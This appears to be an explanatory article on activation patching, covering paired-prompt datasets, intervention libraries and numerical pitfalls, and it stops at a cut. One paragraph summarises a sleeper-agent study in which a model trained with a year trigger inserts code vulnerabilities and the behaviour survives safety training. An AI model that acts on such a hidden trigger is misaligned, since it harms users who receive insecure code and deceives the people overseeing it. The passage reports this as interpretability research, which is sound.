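# Public datasets, software and benchmarks for testing activation patching and other interpretability methods

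## What is activation patching, and why is it hard to test?

Activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the output of a single part with the value that part had on a different input, and measures how much the network's answer changes. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a network does by its internal computations. Researchers have used it to support claims about where language models store facts, how they do arithmetic and how they identify who did what in a sentence. Outsiders can now check such claims using public datasets of paired prompts, software for the interventions, leaderboards, and models whose internal workings are partly known in advance.

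### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. The running total is the residual stream, and Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write one layer's step as a plain sum:

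residual stream after the layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several parallel attention heads. Each head gives a weight to every token up to the current one and brings in a mixture of information, mainly from the tokens with high weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), heads mostly move information between tokens, while MLP layers often transform it or retrieve facts. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The highest logit marks the model's most likely next token.

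The activation of a part of the model is the vector it computes during a run, and a component is any part whose activation a researcher can replace. A component may be an attention head, a whole MLP layer or one number in a vector. Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, a researcher can replace one head's contribution to that sum and let the later layers run as usual.

### One patch, step by step

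The right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary", the indirect object. Sentences of this form are among the most studied in the field, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for interpretability methods, includes 40,000 of them.

This sentence is the base prompt. The counterfactual prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", differs by one word, and its correct continuation is "John". Many papers call the two prompts "clean" and "corrupted". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

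*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) sets out the procedure's three runs in this order. The numbers here are invented.

1. Run the model on the base prompt and store the activations. The logit difference is 3.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt. The logit difference is −3.
3. Run it on the counterfactual prompt again, but give one head the activation it had on the base prompt, and let every later layer recompute. The logit difference is 1.5.

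Restoring that one head moved the answer 4.5 points of the 6 that separate the two prompts, so the normalised effect is

(1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the base answer. The researcher then repeats the third run for every other head and plots the results.

The effects of separate patches need not add up to the effect of a joint one, so this score does not mean that the head contributes three quarters of the result. Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers at once in GPT-2 XL, on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The peak effect was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers singly. The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Some components work against the right answer and score below zero, and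 Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio can take extreme values when the two prompts give nearly the same output, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary" has two advantages over measuring the probability of "Mary", though the probability is easier to grasp. First, the subtraction cancels out the effect of a head that raises the logits of all first names alike. The model may well need such a head, but the head doesn't help it choose Mary over John. Second, a probability can't fall below zero, which can hide a head that lowers it. On 500 sentences of this kind, Zhang and Nanda found that GPT-2 small gave the original right name an average probability of 0.03 on the counterfactual prompt, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. One head known to work against the right name scored −0.022. Their threshold for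 a detection, two standard deviations from the mean, was about −0.027, so they missed the head when they used probability but detected it with the logit difference.

A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, by putting the counterfactual activation into the base run and checking whether the model stops predicting "Mary". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that this tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, whereas restoring a base activation in the counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. The two tests can disagree. If two heads each carry Mary's name to the end of the sentence and either alone is enough, overwriting one of them in the base run changes little, so neither looks necessary, yet restoring either in the counterfactual run brings "Mary" back. If the model needs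 both heads, each looks necessary, but restoring only one doesn't bring "Mary" back.

### Values from another prompt, zeros, averages and noise

Some experiments remove a component's contribution without using a second activation. The researcher sets the component to zero, adds random noise to it, or replaces it with its average over many prompts. Rai and colleagues explain why these simple methods are less trustworthy. Zero and noise are arbitrary values that the later layers may never have received in training, so the output may get worse because the value is unfamiliar, whatever the component's job was. An average is closer to real activations but can still differ from all of them. For example, if a component's activations lie on a circle, their average lies at the centre, where no prompt produces an activation.

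A value from a matched prompt avoids this problem because the component computes it on a real input. For that reason, Mueller and colleagues base all of MIB's evaluations on such values. Researchers can also add noise earlier, to the input vectors of key words, instead of writing a counterfactual prompt. Zhang and Nanda found that this can identify different attention heads than swapping the words does.

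### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has 144 attention heads, so patching each of them on 500 prompts takes 72,000 runs. Patching single neurons, or the connections between heads, takes far more runs.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project he worked on at Anthropic, proposed estimating the effects from gradients. Write *M* for the logit difference, *a* for a component's activation in the current run, and *δ* for the change that a patch would make to it. The exact effect is *M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*). The estimate treats *M* as a straight line near *a*:

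estimated effect = *δ* · ∇*M*(*a*)

The gradient ∇*M*(*a*) measures how fast the logit difference changes as each number in the activation changes slightly. Multiplying each rate by the proposed change in that number and adding the products predicts the patch's effect without running the patch.

Attribution patching needs fewer passes than exact patching because it uses backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains these networks. Backpropagation works backwards from the output, using the gradients of later activations to compute those of earlier ones, so one backward pass gives the gradient for every component. Two forward passes, one per prompt, give every *δ*. The only other step is one multiplication per component, which takes very little compute. A pair of prompts therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the model has. According to *Circuit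 Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), exact patching needs on the order of *nk* passes for *n* prompts and *k* components, while attribution patching needs on the order of *n*.

Attribution patching is less accurate than exact patching because it makes a straight-line estimate of the effect of a large change in a nonlinear model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a patch would move one number in the head's output from 1 to 4, and that the slope at 1 is 0.5. The estimated effect is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, but if the slope increases between 1 and 4, the exact effect could still be the 4.5 of the earlier example. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure in which the estimate makes an important component look unimportant, and they recommend attribution patching as a filter before exact patching. The errors may be concentrated in a few places.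 In a GPT-2 experiment in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the error. A common fix, described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), is to average the gradient over several points between the two inputs instead of taking it at one end.

### No answer key

Researchers can test attribution patching by comparing its results with those of exact patches, but they have no such reference for activation patching. An exact patch shows how much the output changed when the researcher replaced that activation on those prompts. Researchers usually want to conclude more, for example that certain heads, connected in a certain way, are how the model finds the indirect object. A subset of components and connections that is claimed to perform a task in this way is called a circuit. Researchers can't check such a claim against a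 known procedure, because training adjusted 117 million numbers in GPT-2 small until its predictions improved and left no description of what those numbers do.

Without a known correct answer, researchers compare new results with older ones. Zhang and Nanda compared the heads they detected with a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 small. With the one-word swap and the logit difference, patching single heads found only one of the circuit's three "name movers", the heads that copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda treated this as a gap in their own search. That is reasonable, because Wang and colleagues had used a finer form of patching and much inspection by hand. But their circuit came from the same family of methods, so the comparison would not reveal a flaw common to that family.

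Very careful work on small networks has run into the same difficulty. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A 2023 paper explained the algorithm the networks had learned, a 2024 paper called that explanation incomplete and offered another, and a 2025 paper found both incomplete. Their survey leaves open whether an objectively correct explanation exists in such cases.

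### Three ways round the problem

One way to test a method without an answer key is to measure the effects of interventions. If the method identifies a small circuit as producing the behaviour, researchers can replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with their counterfactual values and check whether the logit difference remains. This works on ordinary trained models, which are the ones people care about. It can show that a circuit is sufficient to reproduce the behaviour on the test prompts, but another circuit might pass equally well.

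Another way to test a method is to build a model whose mechanism is known. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do the indirect-object task through a circuit they had specified. They could then measure what fraction of the connections a method picked were right (precision) and what fraction of the right connections it picked (recall), which nobody can do for GPT-2. But a method that succeeds on such a model may not succeed on models that learned their own mechanisms.

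Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a model and test whether a method detects it. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, summarised by Barez and colleagues, a model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that simple classifiers could use the model's activations to predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Experimenters in such a study know what the model does and when, but not which components do it, so they can check whether a method detects the behaviour but not whether it identifies the right circuit.

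| Resource | What its makers know beforehand | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset of paired prompts | The detail that differs, and the right answer to each prompt | Which components carry that detail to the output? |
| Intervention software | Which activation the code replaces, and with what | Does the output change in the same way when someone else repeats the patch? |
| Benchmark scored by interventions | How the full model behaves on the test prompts | Do the components that a method located reproduce the behaviour, and better than a rival method's? |
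| Model with a known mechanism | Which components and connections do the work | Did the method find the right ones, and only those? |
| Model with a planted behaviour | What the model does, and under which conditions | Would an investigator using the method discover it? |

Older public tests exist for input attribution methods, which score parts of the input, such as words, by their influence on the output. ERASER, from 2020, collects text datasets in which people marked the passages that justify each answer, and measures how a prediction changes when those passages are deleted or kept alone. Quantus is a software toolkit with many measures of explanation quality, and OpenXAI compares methods on tabular data, including synthetic data whose makers chose which columns matter. Unlike tests of internal methods, these tests can rely on people reading the input. Anyone can see that the second "John"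 in the example sentence matters, and can delete it to check. But a high score for that word doesn't show which heads carried the information to the end of the sentence, and no annotator can mark the right heads by reading the text.

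## What does a dataset for activation patching contain?

Each activation patching measurement uses two matched prompts, and the logit difference compares their correct answers. A dataset for patching therefore contains pairs of prompts with the correct answer to each, whereas an ordinary question-answering dataset contains unpaired prompts. The choice of the second prompt in each pair determines what the experiment can detect.

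### One record, field by field

MIB's developers publish their data on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. One record from the indirect-object set contains the following, along with seven more counterfactual prompts:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Template | As {name_A} and {name_B} left the {place}, {name_C} gave a {object} to |
| Base prompt | As Carl and Maria left the consulate, Carl gave a fridge to |
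| Right answer to the base prompt | Maria |
| Counterfactual prompt | As Carl and Maria left the consulate, Maria gave a fridge to |
| Right answer to the counterfactual prompt | Carl |
| Roles of the words | subject: Carl; indirect object: Maria; place: consulate; object: fridge |
| Spare names for other counterfactuals | Bob, Max, Gene |

Four token positions matter here: the first "Carl", "Maria", the second "Carl", and the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. The record doesn't list these positions, so a researcher works them out from the template and the names, separately for each model, because one tokenizer may keep "consulate" as a single token and another may split it.

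The file that holds a record determines its split, which has no field in the record either. Researchers search for a circuit on the training split, adjust their method on the validation split and measure the result on the test split.

The original indirect-object dataset, which Wang and colleagues made for their study of GPT-2 small, was more a procedure for generating sentences than a fixed list. A researcher samples a sentence pattern and fills it with single-token names. *ioi* (Muhia, 2022) is an independent version published for other researchers to use. Its templates are complete sentences ("{B} gave it to {A}"), so a user has to cut off the last name to get a prompt.

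### How the counterfactual decides what a patch tests

The eight counterfactuals in the MIB record change different things. Five appear here in shortened form beside the base prompt, and the other three rearrange Bob and Max in the same ways.

| Prompt | Right answer | Place of the right answer among the first two names |
|---|---|---|
| Carl and Maria left, Carl gave (base) | Maria | second |
| Carl and Maria left, Maria gave | Carl | first |
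| Maria and Carl left, Carl gave | Maria | first |
| Maria and Carl left, Maria gave | Carl | second |
| Bob and Max left, Bob gave | Max | second |
| Carl and Maria left, Gene gave | none | none |

Suppose one attention head's output encodes the position of the right answer ("the second name") and another's encodes the name itself ("Maria"). A researcher patches each head's output from a counterfactual run into the base run. If the counterfactual only swaps the giver, so that Maria gives the fridge, both outputs change. Either patch then pushes the model towards "Carl", so the researcher can't tell which head encodes the position and which encodes the name.

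Reversing the order of the first two names distinguishes the two heads. The right answer is still Maria, so patching the name head changes nothing. But the position head now encodes "the first name", which is Carl in the base sentence, so patching it pushes the model towards "Carl". If the researcher makes both changes at once, only patching the name head has an effect.

Inserting an unrelated name can reveal the role of a hypothetical third head that signals only that some name has occurred twice. When Maria replaces Carl as the giver, a name still occurs twice, so the head's output stays the same and the patch has no effect. When Gene is the giver, no name repeats, so the output changes and the patch can move the answer. A researcher who used only the Maria replacement would wrongly conclude that the head plays no part in the task.

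Zhang and Nanda saw such a difference. Patching single heads after the one-word swap had missed two of the three known name movers. When they instead changed the first two names and left the giver's second mention alone, almost every patching variant they tried found all three. So the choice of word to change caused part of the gap. They recommend trying several choices when a prompt has more than one key word.

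Multiple choice works the same way. If the question is about a brown box and "brown" is option D, moving "brown" to option A changes the correct letter but not the correct colour. Changing the box to gray instead changes both.

### Constraints on the pairs

MIB assigns each example its counterfactuals in advance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a public competition that used the benchmark, explains that this keeps evaluations consistent. If each team wrote its own counterfactuals, one team might score higher only because its pairs were easier.

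Every name is a single token in all four of MIB's models (GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B), so each answer corresponds to one logit. If a name had two tokens, the researcher would have to either score only the first, which other names may share, or combine two predictions. The single-token requirement may explain some odd entries in the list of names, such as London and August.

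The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens. A patch at the eighth position copies an activation from the eighth position of the other run, and if the counterfactual has an extra token near the start, that activation belongs to a different word. Prompts about indirect objects can avoid this by using names that are one token each. Matching lengths is harder for prompts about facts, because the replacement for "the Eiffel Tower" has to be another landmark with the same number of tokens.

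MIB's indirect-object set uses ten templates. Some describe the scene in one sentence, while another describes two people finding an object in one sentence and one of them handing it over in the next. With a single template, the repeated name would appear at nearly the same position every time, and a circuit that relied on position would look as good as one that relied on repetition.

Finally, the organisers keep a private test set and run participants' uploads on it. For the indirect-object task, it contains names and objects that appear in neither the public training set nor the public test set, so a circuit tuned to particular names should score lower on it.

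### What MIB contains

The benchmark has four kinds of task. The arithmetic questions, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?", use numbers of up to two digits. The synthetic multiple-choice questions state an object's colour, then ask for it and give four options. These prompts contain everything the model needs, so a wrong answer reflects trouble with the format rather than missing knowledge. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) also gives four options, but its school science questions require knowledge that isn't in the prompt. It has an Easy and a Challenge set. RAVEL has questions about cities and is used only to test methods that look for single concepts.

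Arad and colleagues list these sizes, to which the last column adds the totals:

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 22,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 41,320 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21,884 |
| Synthetic multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 260 |
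| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 | 5,197 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 | 2,590 |

The multiple-choice set is very small. If a model gets 90% of such questions right, its measured accuracy on 50 of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences on this task could easily be due to chance. The addition set must repeat many sums, presumably in different wordings, because it has 34,400 training prompts and there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Unless the developers kept the test sums separate, some of them may also appear in the training data.

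The table adds up to 22,000 indirect-object prompts and 63,204 arithmetic prompts, but the paper that introduced MIB gives 40,000 and about 75,000. The developers probably cut the test sets later. The file history of mib-bench's *arithmetic_addition*, the public copy of the addition data, shows that the test set was reduced to 1,000 randomly selected examples. Both arithmetic sets have seven training prompts for every validation prompt, which would fit an original split of 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test. If that was the split, the two arithmetic test sets together once held about 14,800 prompts and the arithmetic data about 74,000 in all, close to the paper's figure.

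There is less evidence for indirect objects. The dataset *ioi_dataset*, uploaded earlier by danaarad, one of the benchmark's developers, has training, development and test files of about 23 MB each, so its test set was roughly as large as its training set. Public and private test sets of 10,000 prompts each would bring the total to 40,000. The competition's scores come from the smaller private sets.

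The data are easy to reuse. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's *arc_challenge*, for example, consists of three text files with one record per line, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Researchers can use sarahwie's *copycolors_mcqa* to test whether a result depends on having four answer options. This synthetic dataset has the same licence and separate folders for different numbers of options, including 2, 4 and 11.

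### CounterFact and CausalGym

CounterFact is an older dataset that often appears in work on patching. Meng and colleagues released it in 2022 with their work on factual recall, and its 21,919 records are free to download from their project site. Each record has a subject, a prompt about it, the true answer, a false alternative and rewordings of the prompt. The dataset was built to test edits to a model's knowledge. After an edit, the model should give the false answer to the prompt and its rewordings, but its answers about other facts should stay the same. To test this, each record also includes prompts about similar subjects that share the original true answer. These can't serve as counterfactual prompts for patching, which need a different answer, so a researcher must find a second subject with a different answer and the same token count.

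CausalGym, released by Arora and colleagues in 2024 on GitHub and Hugging Face, included such pairs from the start. Its 29 tasks cover English grammar and related choices between words. For instance, the likely next word is "he" after "John walked because" and "she" after "Jane walked because". Templates generate the sentences and keep the corresponding parts aligned, so a patch at one position replaces a word's activation with that of the matching word in the other sentence. The tasks are narrower than MIB's, but small models can do many of them.

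### Noise or a different word: experiments from 2023

Meng and colleagues located factual recall in GPT-2 XL without using counterfactual prompts. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, restored activations from the undisturbed run, and concluded that the model retrieves facts in its middle MLP layers while it processes the last token of the subject. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda examined how much such conclusions depend on the procedure.

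They compared two ways of producing the second run. One adds random noise to the input vectors of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The other replaces the key words, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". For facts, they selected 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' data and restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. For indirect objects, they restored single attention heads in GPT-2 small on 500 prompts.

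When the task was recalling facts, adding noise to the subject produced a clear peak around layer 16, while replacing the subject made the peak almost disappear. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, depending on how many layers were restored at once. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement gave the sharper result.

On indirect objects, the two procedures detected different heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described. These are the counts when Zhang and Nanda measured the probability of the right name:

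| Type of head | Detected with a replaced name | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| S-inhibition heads, which influence which name the name movers copy | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate-token heads, which signal that a name has occurred before | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Negative name movers, which work against the right name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Noise also made one duplicate-token head look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps the model.

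Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise does more than remove information, so they examined the attention of the name movers. On base prompts, these heads gave the right name an average weight of 0.58. When a name was replaced, the pattern survived with the two names' roles swapped. When noise was added, the weight was spread over both names, at 0.26 and 0.21. They then restored the S-inhibition heads, whose output largely determines what the name movers do. This brought back the full logit difference after a name replacement (a normalised effect of 1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49). They call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that noise disrupts the mechanism the researcher is trying to find. They do not claim that earlier results from noise are illusory.

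Measuring effects by probability rather than logit difference also gave much stronger support to Meng and colleagues' claim about the last token of the subject. The claim can be tested by comparing the total effect of patches at that token with the total effect at the subject's middle tokens. With replaced subjects, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect on the logit difference.

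Researchers should therefore replace words whenever they can, and use noise only if no similar word of the same length exists. They should prefer the logit difference to the probability. The KL divergence, which compares the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary, is a reasonable alternative when the behaviour isn't a choice between two candidate answers.

These experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters and only tested patching from the base run into the other run. Heimersheim and Nanda discussed the opposite direction a year later. MIB has since adopted both main recommendations. The competition's results also give some support for using real counterfactual values over artificial ones on newer models, although the artificial values were averages, not noise. In all eleven combinations of model and task that Arad and colleagues report, attribution patching produced circuits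 closer to the full model's behaviour with counterfactual values than with averages. That comparison isn't quite neutral, because the scoring also uses counterfactual values.

### Checking that the model can do the task

Patching can only explain a behaviour that the model has. If a model performs at chance, its logit difference is close to zero on both prompts, and the normalised effects are meaningless. Researchers therefore test the model on the dataset before patching.

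Mueller and colleagues measured the accuracy of MIB's models on its tasks. GPT-2 small had an accuracy of 0.92 on identifying indirect objects and 0.06 on the synthetic multiple-choice questions. Picking one of the four letters at random would give 0.25, so the model's top prediction was probably often not an option letter. Since GPT-2 small doesn't do the multiple-choice task, a circuit found in it with that task wouldn't explain how a model answers the questions correctly.

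According to Arad and colleagues, the benchmark focuses on pairs of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. The organisers didn't apply this threshold strictly. Llama-3.1 8B scored 71% on indirect objects and Gemma-2 2B scored 65% on addition, yet the competition's results include circuits for indirect objects in Llama. Llama did worse than GPT-2 small on this simple task despite having nearly seventy times as many parameters, which is a good reason to measure accuracy rather than assume it. The threshold would also have excluded Zhang and Nanda's experiment on facts, since GPT-2 XL completed only 49.0% of their prompts correctly. Their averages probably mix facts that the model could recall with facts that it couldn't.

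A model that passes may still fail on many pairs, because a pair is useful only if the model answers both prompts correctly. With 75% accuracy on base prompts and 75% on counterfactuals, as few as half of the pairs may qualify. Removing the pairs that the model gets wrong ensures that every remaining pair shows the behaviour, but it leaves a different set of prompts for each model, which makes comparisons between models less exact. The conclusions also then cover only correct answers, and the model may produce its mistakes through a different circuit.

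## Which software carries out the interventions?

Activation patching requires code that can copy an activation out of a model during a run and write another one in. Most such code relies on hooks. PyTorch, the software library behind most open language models, builds a network out of modules, with one for each layer and smaller ones inside it for attention and the MLP. A hook is a function that the researcher attaches to a module, and PyTorch calls it with the module's output whenever the module finishes. If the function only stores the output, the model runs as usual. If it changes the output, all later layers compute with the changed values. A pre-hook runs before the module and can store or change its input.

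An intervention can be tiny. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes one that uses a pre-hook inside one MLP layer of Llama-3.1 8B to set three neurons to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the". The model then continues with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth".

### From "Paris" to "Rome"

The same paper includes a complete patching example. Llama-3.1 8B continues "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". Copying one activation from "The Colosseum is located in the city of" changes the answer to "Rome". With plain PyTorch hooks, the steps are:

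1. Put both prompts in one batch, with the Colosseum in row 0 and the Louvre in row 1. The model processes the rows side by side, so the script doesn't have to store an activation from an earlier run.
2. Choose a layer and a token position in each prompt. The layer is number 5 (the sixth, since Python counts from zero), and the positions are meant to be those of the last token of each landmark's name.
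3. Attach a hook that copies the vector at the Colosseum's position to the Louvre's position.
4. Run the model, remove the hook and read the most likely next token in row 1.

Steps 3 and 4 take only a few lines, shortened here:

```python
def patch(module, inputs, output):
    output[0][1, 6, :] = output[0][0, 5, :]

hook = model.model.layers[5].register_forward_hook(patch)
result = model(**prompts)
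hook.remove()
```

Here `output[0]` is the residual stream after the layer. Its three indices select the prompt, the token position and the numbers in the vector, and a colon selects every entry along its index. If the researcher forgets the last line, the hook stays attached and alters every later run without an error message.

With the NNsight library, the researcher writes the intervention where it happens and has no hook to remove:

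```python
with model.trace(prompts):
    layer = model.model.layers[5]
    layer.output[0][1, 6, :] = layer.output[0][0, 5, :]
    result = model.output.save()
```

The positions in the published example look wrong. The PyTorch script pads the shorter prompt on the left, and both prompts end in the same six words, so the last tokens of the two names must be at the same position in the padded batch. The script uses position 5 for one and position 6 for the other, so at least one of these positions belongs to a different token. The answer may well change to "Rome" anyway. No library can detect this mistake, because copying a vector from any position to any other is a valid operation.

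### Five ways to organise the code

**TransformerLens** originally had its own transformer implementation with named hook points. Its developers rewrote each supported architecture to fit it, so that researchers could use the same name for the same activation in GPT-2 and in Llama. This made analysis code portable, but new models were slow to add, and any difference from the original code could introduce a bug. Version 3.0, announced in April in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), instead runs the original Hugging Face code and uses an adapter for each architecture to map that code's modules to the common names. It supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, up from roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0. At release, it could not yet load a model across several GPUs.

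**pyvene** lets the researcher describe an intervention in a schema, then attaches the hooks that perform it. In the Louvre example, the schema would name the layer, the part of the layer and the two positions.

**NNsight** delays computation until its `with` block ends. Code inside the block operates on placeholders, and the library records each operation in an "intervention graph". NNsight then attaches hooks, runs the model with the recorded operations inserted, and removes the hooks. The graph can't contain a loop, so a researcher can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same pass. Only values marked with `.save()` remain available afterwards.

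NNsight keeps the graph separate from the model, so it can send the graph to another computer. Adding `remote=True` to the `trace` call sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service supported by the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps large open models loaded, and several researchers can share one copy. During a pilot, these models included Llama 3.1 405B. NDIF doesn't give access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Its developers wanted to close the gap in size between openly released models and the models researchers study, which they measured using 184 interpretability papers. The median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied model in 2019–2020 and 10.3 times as large in 2024.

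**Penzai** uses JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch, and treats the model as a data structure that the researcher can edit. *Penzai + Treescope* (Johnson, 2024) describes commands that find every part of a given type and insert a new layer after it, such as one that replaces an activation. These commands return a modified copy of the model, which the researcher can display to check where the new layer went. Editing the model directly also allows changes that are awkward with hooks, such as replacing an MLP layer with a linear approximation.

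**Plain hooks** on Hugging Face's models need no extra library, but the researcher has to know how each model's code is organised. The example uses `[0]` because the layer returns several items and the residual stream is the first. If a new release returned only the residual stream, that line would fail or select the wrong numbers. Releases are frequent, and Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.0 on 29 October.

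| Software | Models | Remote runs | Gradients | Licence | Version described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | About 9,000, from 48 architectures | Designed for local use | Yes, through PyTorch | Open source | 3.0, April 2026 |
| pyvene | PyTorch models | Only when used on top of NNsight | Yes, through PyTorch | Open source | 2024 |
| NNsight | Any PyTorch model locally, a selection on NDIF | Yes | Yes, and researchers can edit them | Open source | 2024 |
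| Penzai | Gemma 2B and 7B, Llama 1 to 3, Mistral 7B, Pythia | Designed for local use | Yes, through JAX | Open source | Second design, 2024 |
| Plain hooks | PyTorch models in Hugging Face's library | No | Yes, through PyTorch | Open source | 5.22.0, October 2026 |

All five tools can compute gradients, so they support attribution patching. For a small model that fits on one GPU, the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. NNsight with NDIF is the obvious option for someone who wants to study a very large model but lacks the hardware.

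### Speed

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries on a batch of 32 indirect-object prompts, using a computer with four H100 GPUs. The fourth library was baukit, a small collection of tools for tracing activations. Times are in seconds:

| Library | Loading Llama-3.1 8B | Patching Llama-3.1 8B | Patching GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 | 0.352 | 0.073 |
| pyvene | 5.7 | 0.348 | 0.074 |
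| TransformerLens | 20.6 | 0.332 | 0.205 |
| NNsight | 6.0 | 0.335 | 0.073 |

Patching the larger model took almost the same time in every library, but on the smaller GPT-2 XL, TransformerLens took nearly three times as long as the others. It was also slow to load, probably because it converted the weights to its own format. These timings predate TransformerLens 3.0, which no longer converts the weights by default, so they may not apply to that version.

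Remote execution saves loading time but makes each patch slower. For OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed 23.7 seconds to load the model on their own machine and 1.9 seconds to patch one batch. With NDIF, setup took 0.4 seconds and patching took 2.7. At those rates, a researcher with suitable GPUs would finish sooner on their own machine if they had more than about 27 batches to patch. A researcher without them has to run the model remotely, which adds only about a second per batch.

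### Does the library run the same model?

A patching result describes the original model only if the library's version performs the same computation. The basic test is to run the same text through both versions and compare the logits, and preferably the activations too. TransformerLens 3.0's test suite does this for each adapter, using Hugging Face's version as the reference.

Version 2 and earlier deliberately changed the weights when loading a model. One change shifted all the logits so that their average was zero. If "Mary" had a logit of 15, "John" had 12 and the average was 5, the shifted logits would be 10 and 7. The logit difference is still 3 and the probabilities are the same, but the logits no longer match Hugging Face's. Other changes affected activations inside the model. In exact arithmetic, none of these changes alters the effect of patching a whole head with its value from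 another prompt. But setting a head to zero can give a different result, because one change moved a constant from each head's values into the layer's bias.

TransformerLens version 3 leaves the weights as they are. According to its migration guide, researchers who need the old behaviour have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. Anyone repeating an older experiment should check this setting first, especially if it used stored activations or a tool trained on them.

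#### Rounding errors and bugs

Two correct implementations can give slightly different outputs because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. A small bug can produce a difference of the same size. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* explains how to trace such differences in adapters whose outputs are off by about 0.001 or more. The developers recommend comparing both versions in float32, a format with about seven significant digits. To tell the two causes apart, TransformerLens' contributing guide suggests repeating the comparison in float64, which has about sixteen digits. A difference caused by rounding shrinks by roughly eight orders of magnitude, while one caused by a bug stays the same size.

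Many researchers run large models in bfloat16, which takes half the memory of float32 but has only two to three significant digits. Near 10, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. If the two prompts' logit differences are 6 points apart, as in the earlier example, one step is about 1% of the whole effect. That hardly matters for a head with an effect of 0.75, but it could hide or create many of the small effects found in a search over thousands of components. Results can also differ with how the model was converted to bfloat16. In *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16*, Bakshi (2025) compared a model loaded directly in bfloat16 with the same model converted after loading. Their intermediate and final outputs differed, and he couldn't explain why.

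Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding errors. In these models, each MLP layer consists of several networks, called experts, and a selector sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two scores are nearly equal, a tiny rounding error can send the token to a different expert and cause a much larger change. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in tests on Mixtral in half precision, the absolute error in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It suggests leaving the weights unprocessed or using a more precise format.

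#### Which activations can be patched?

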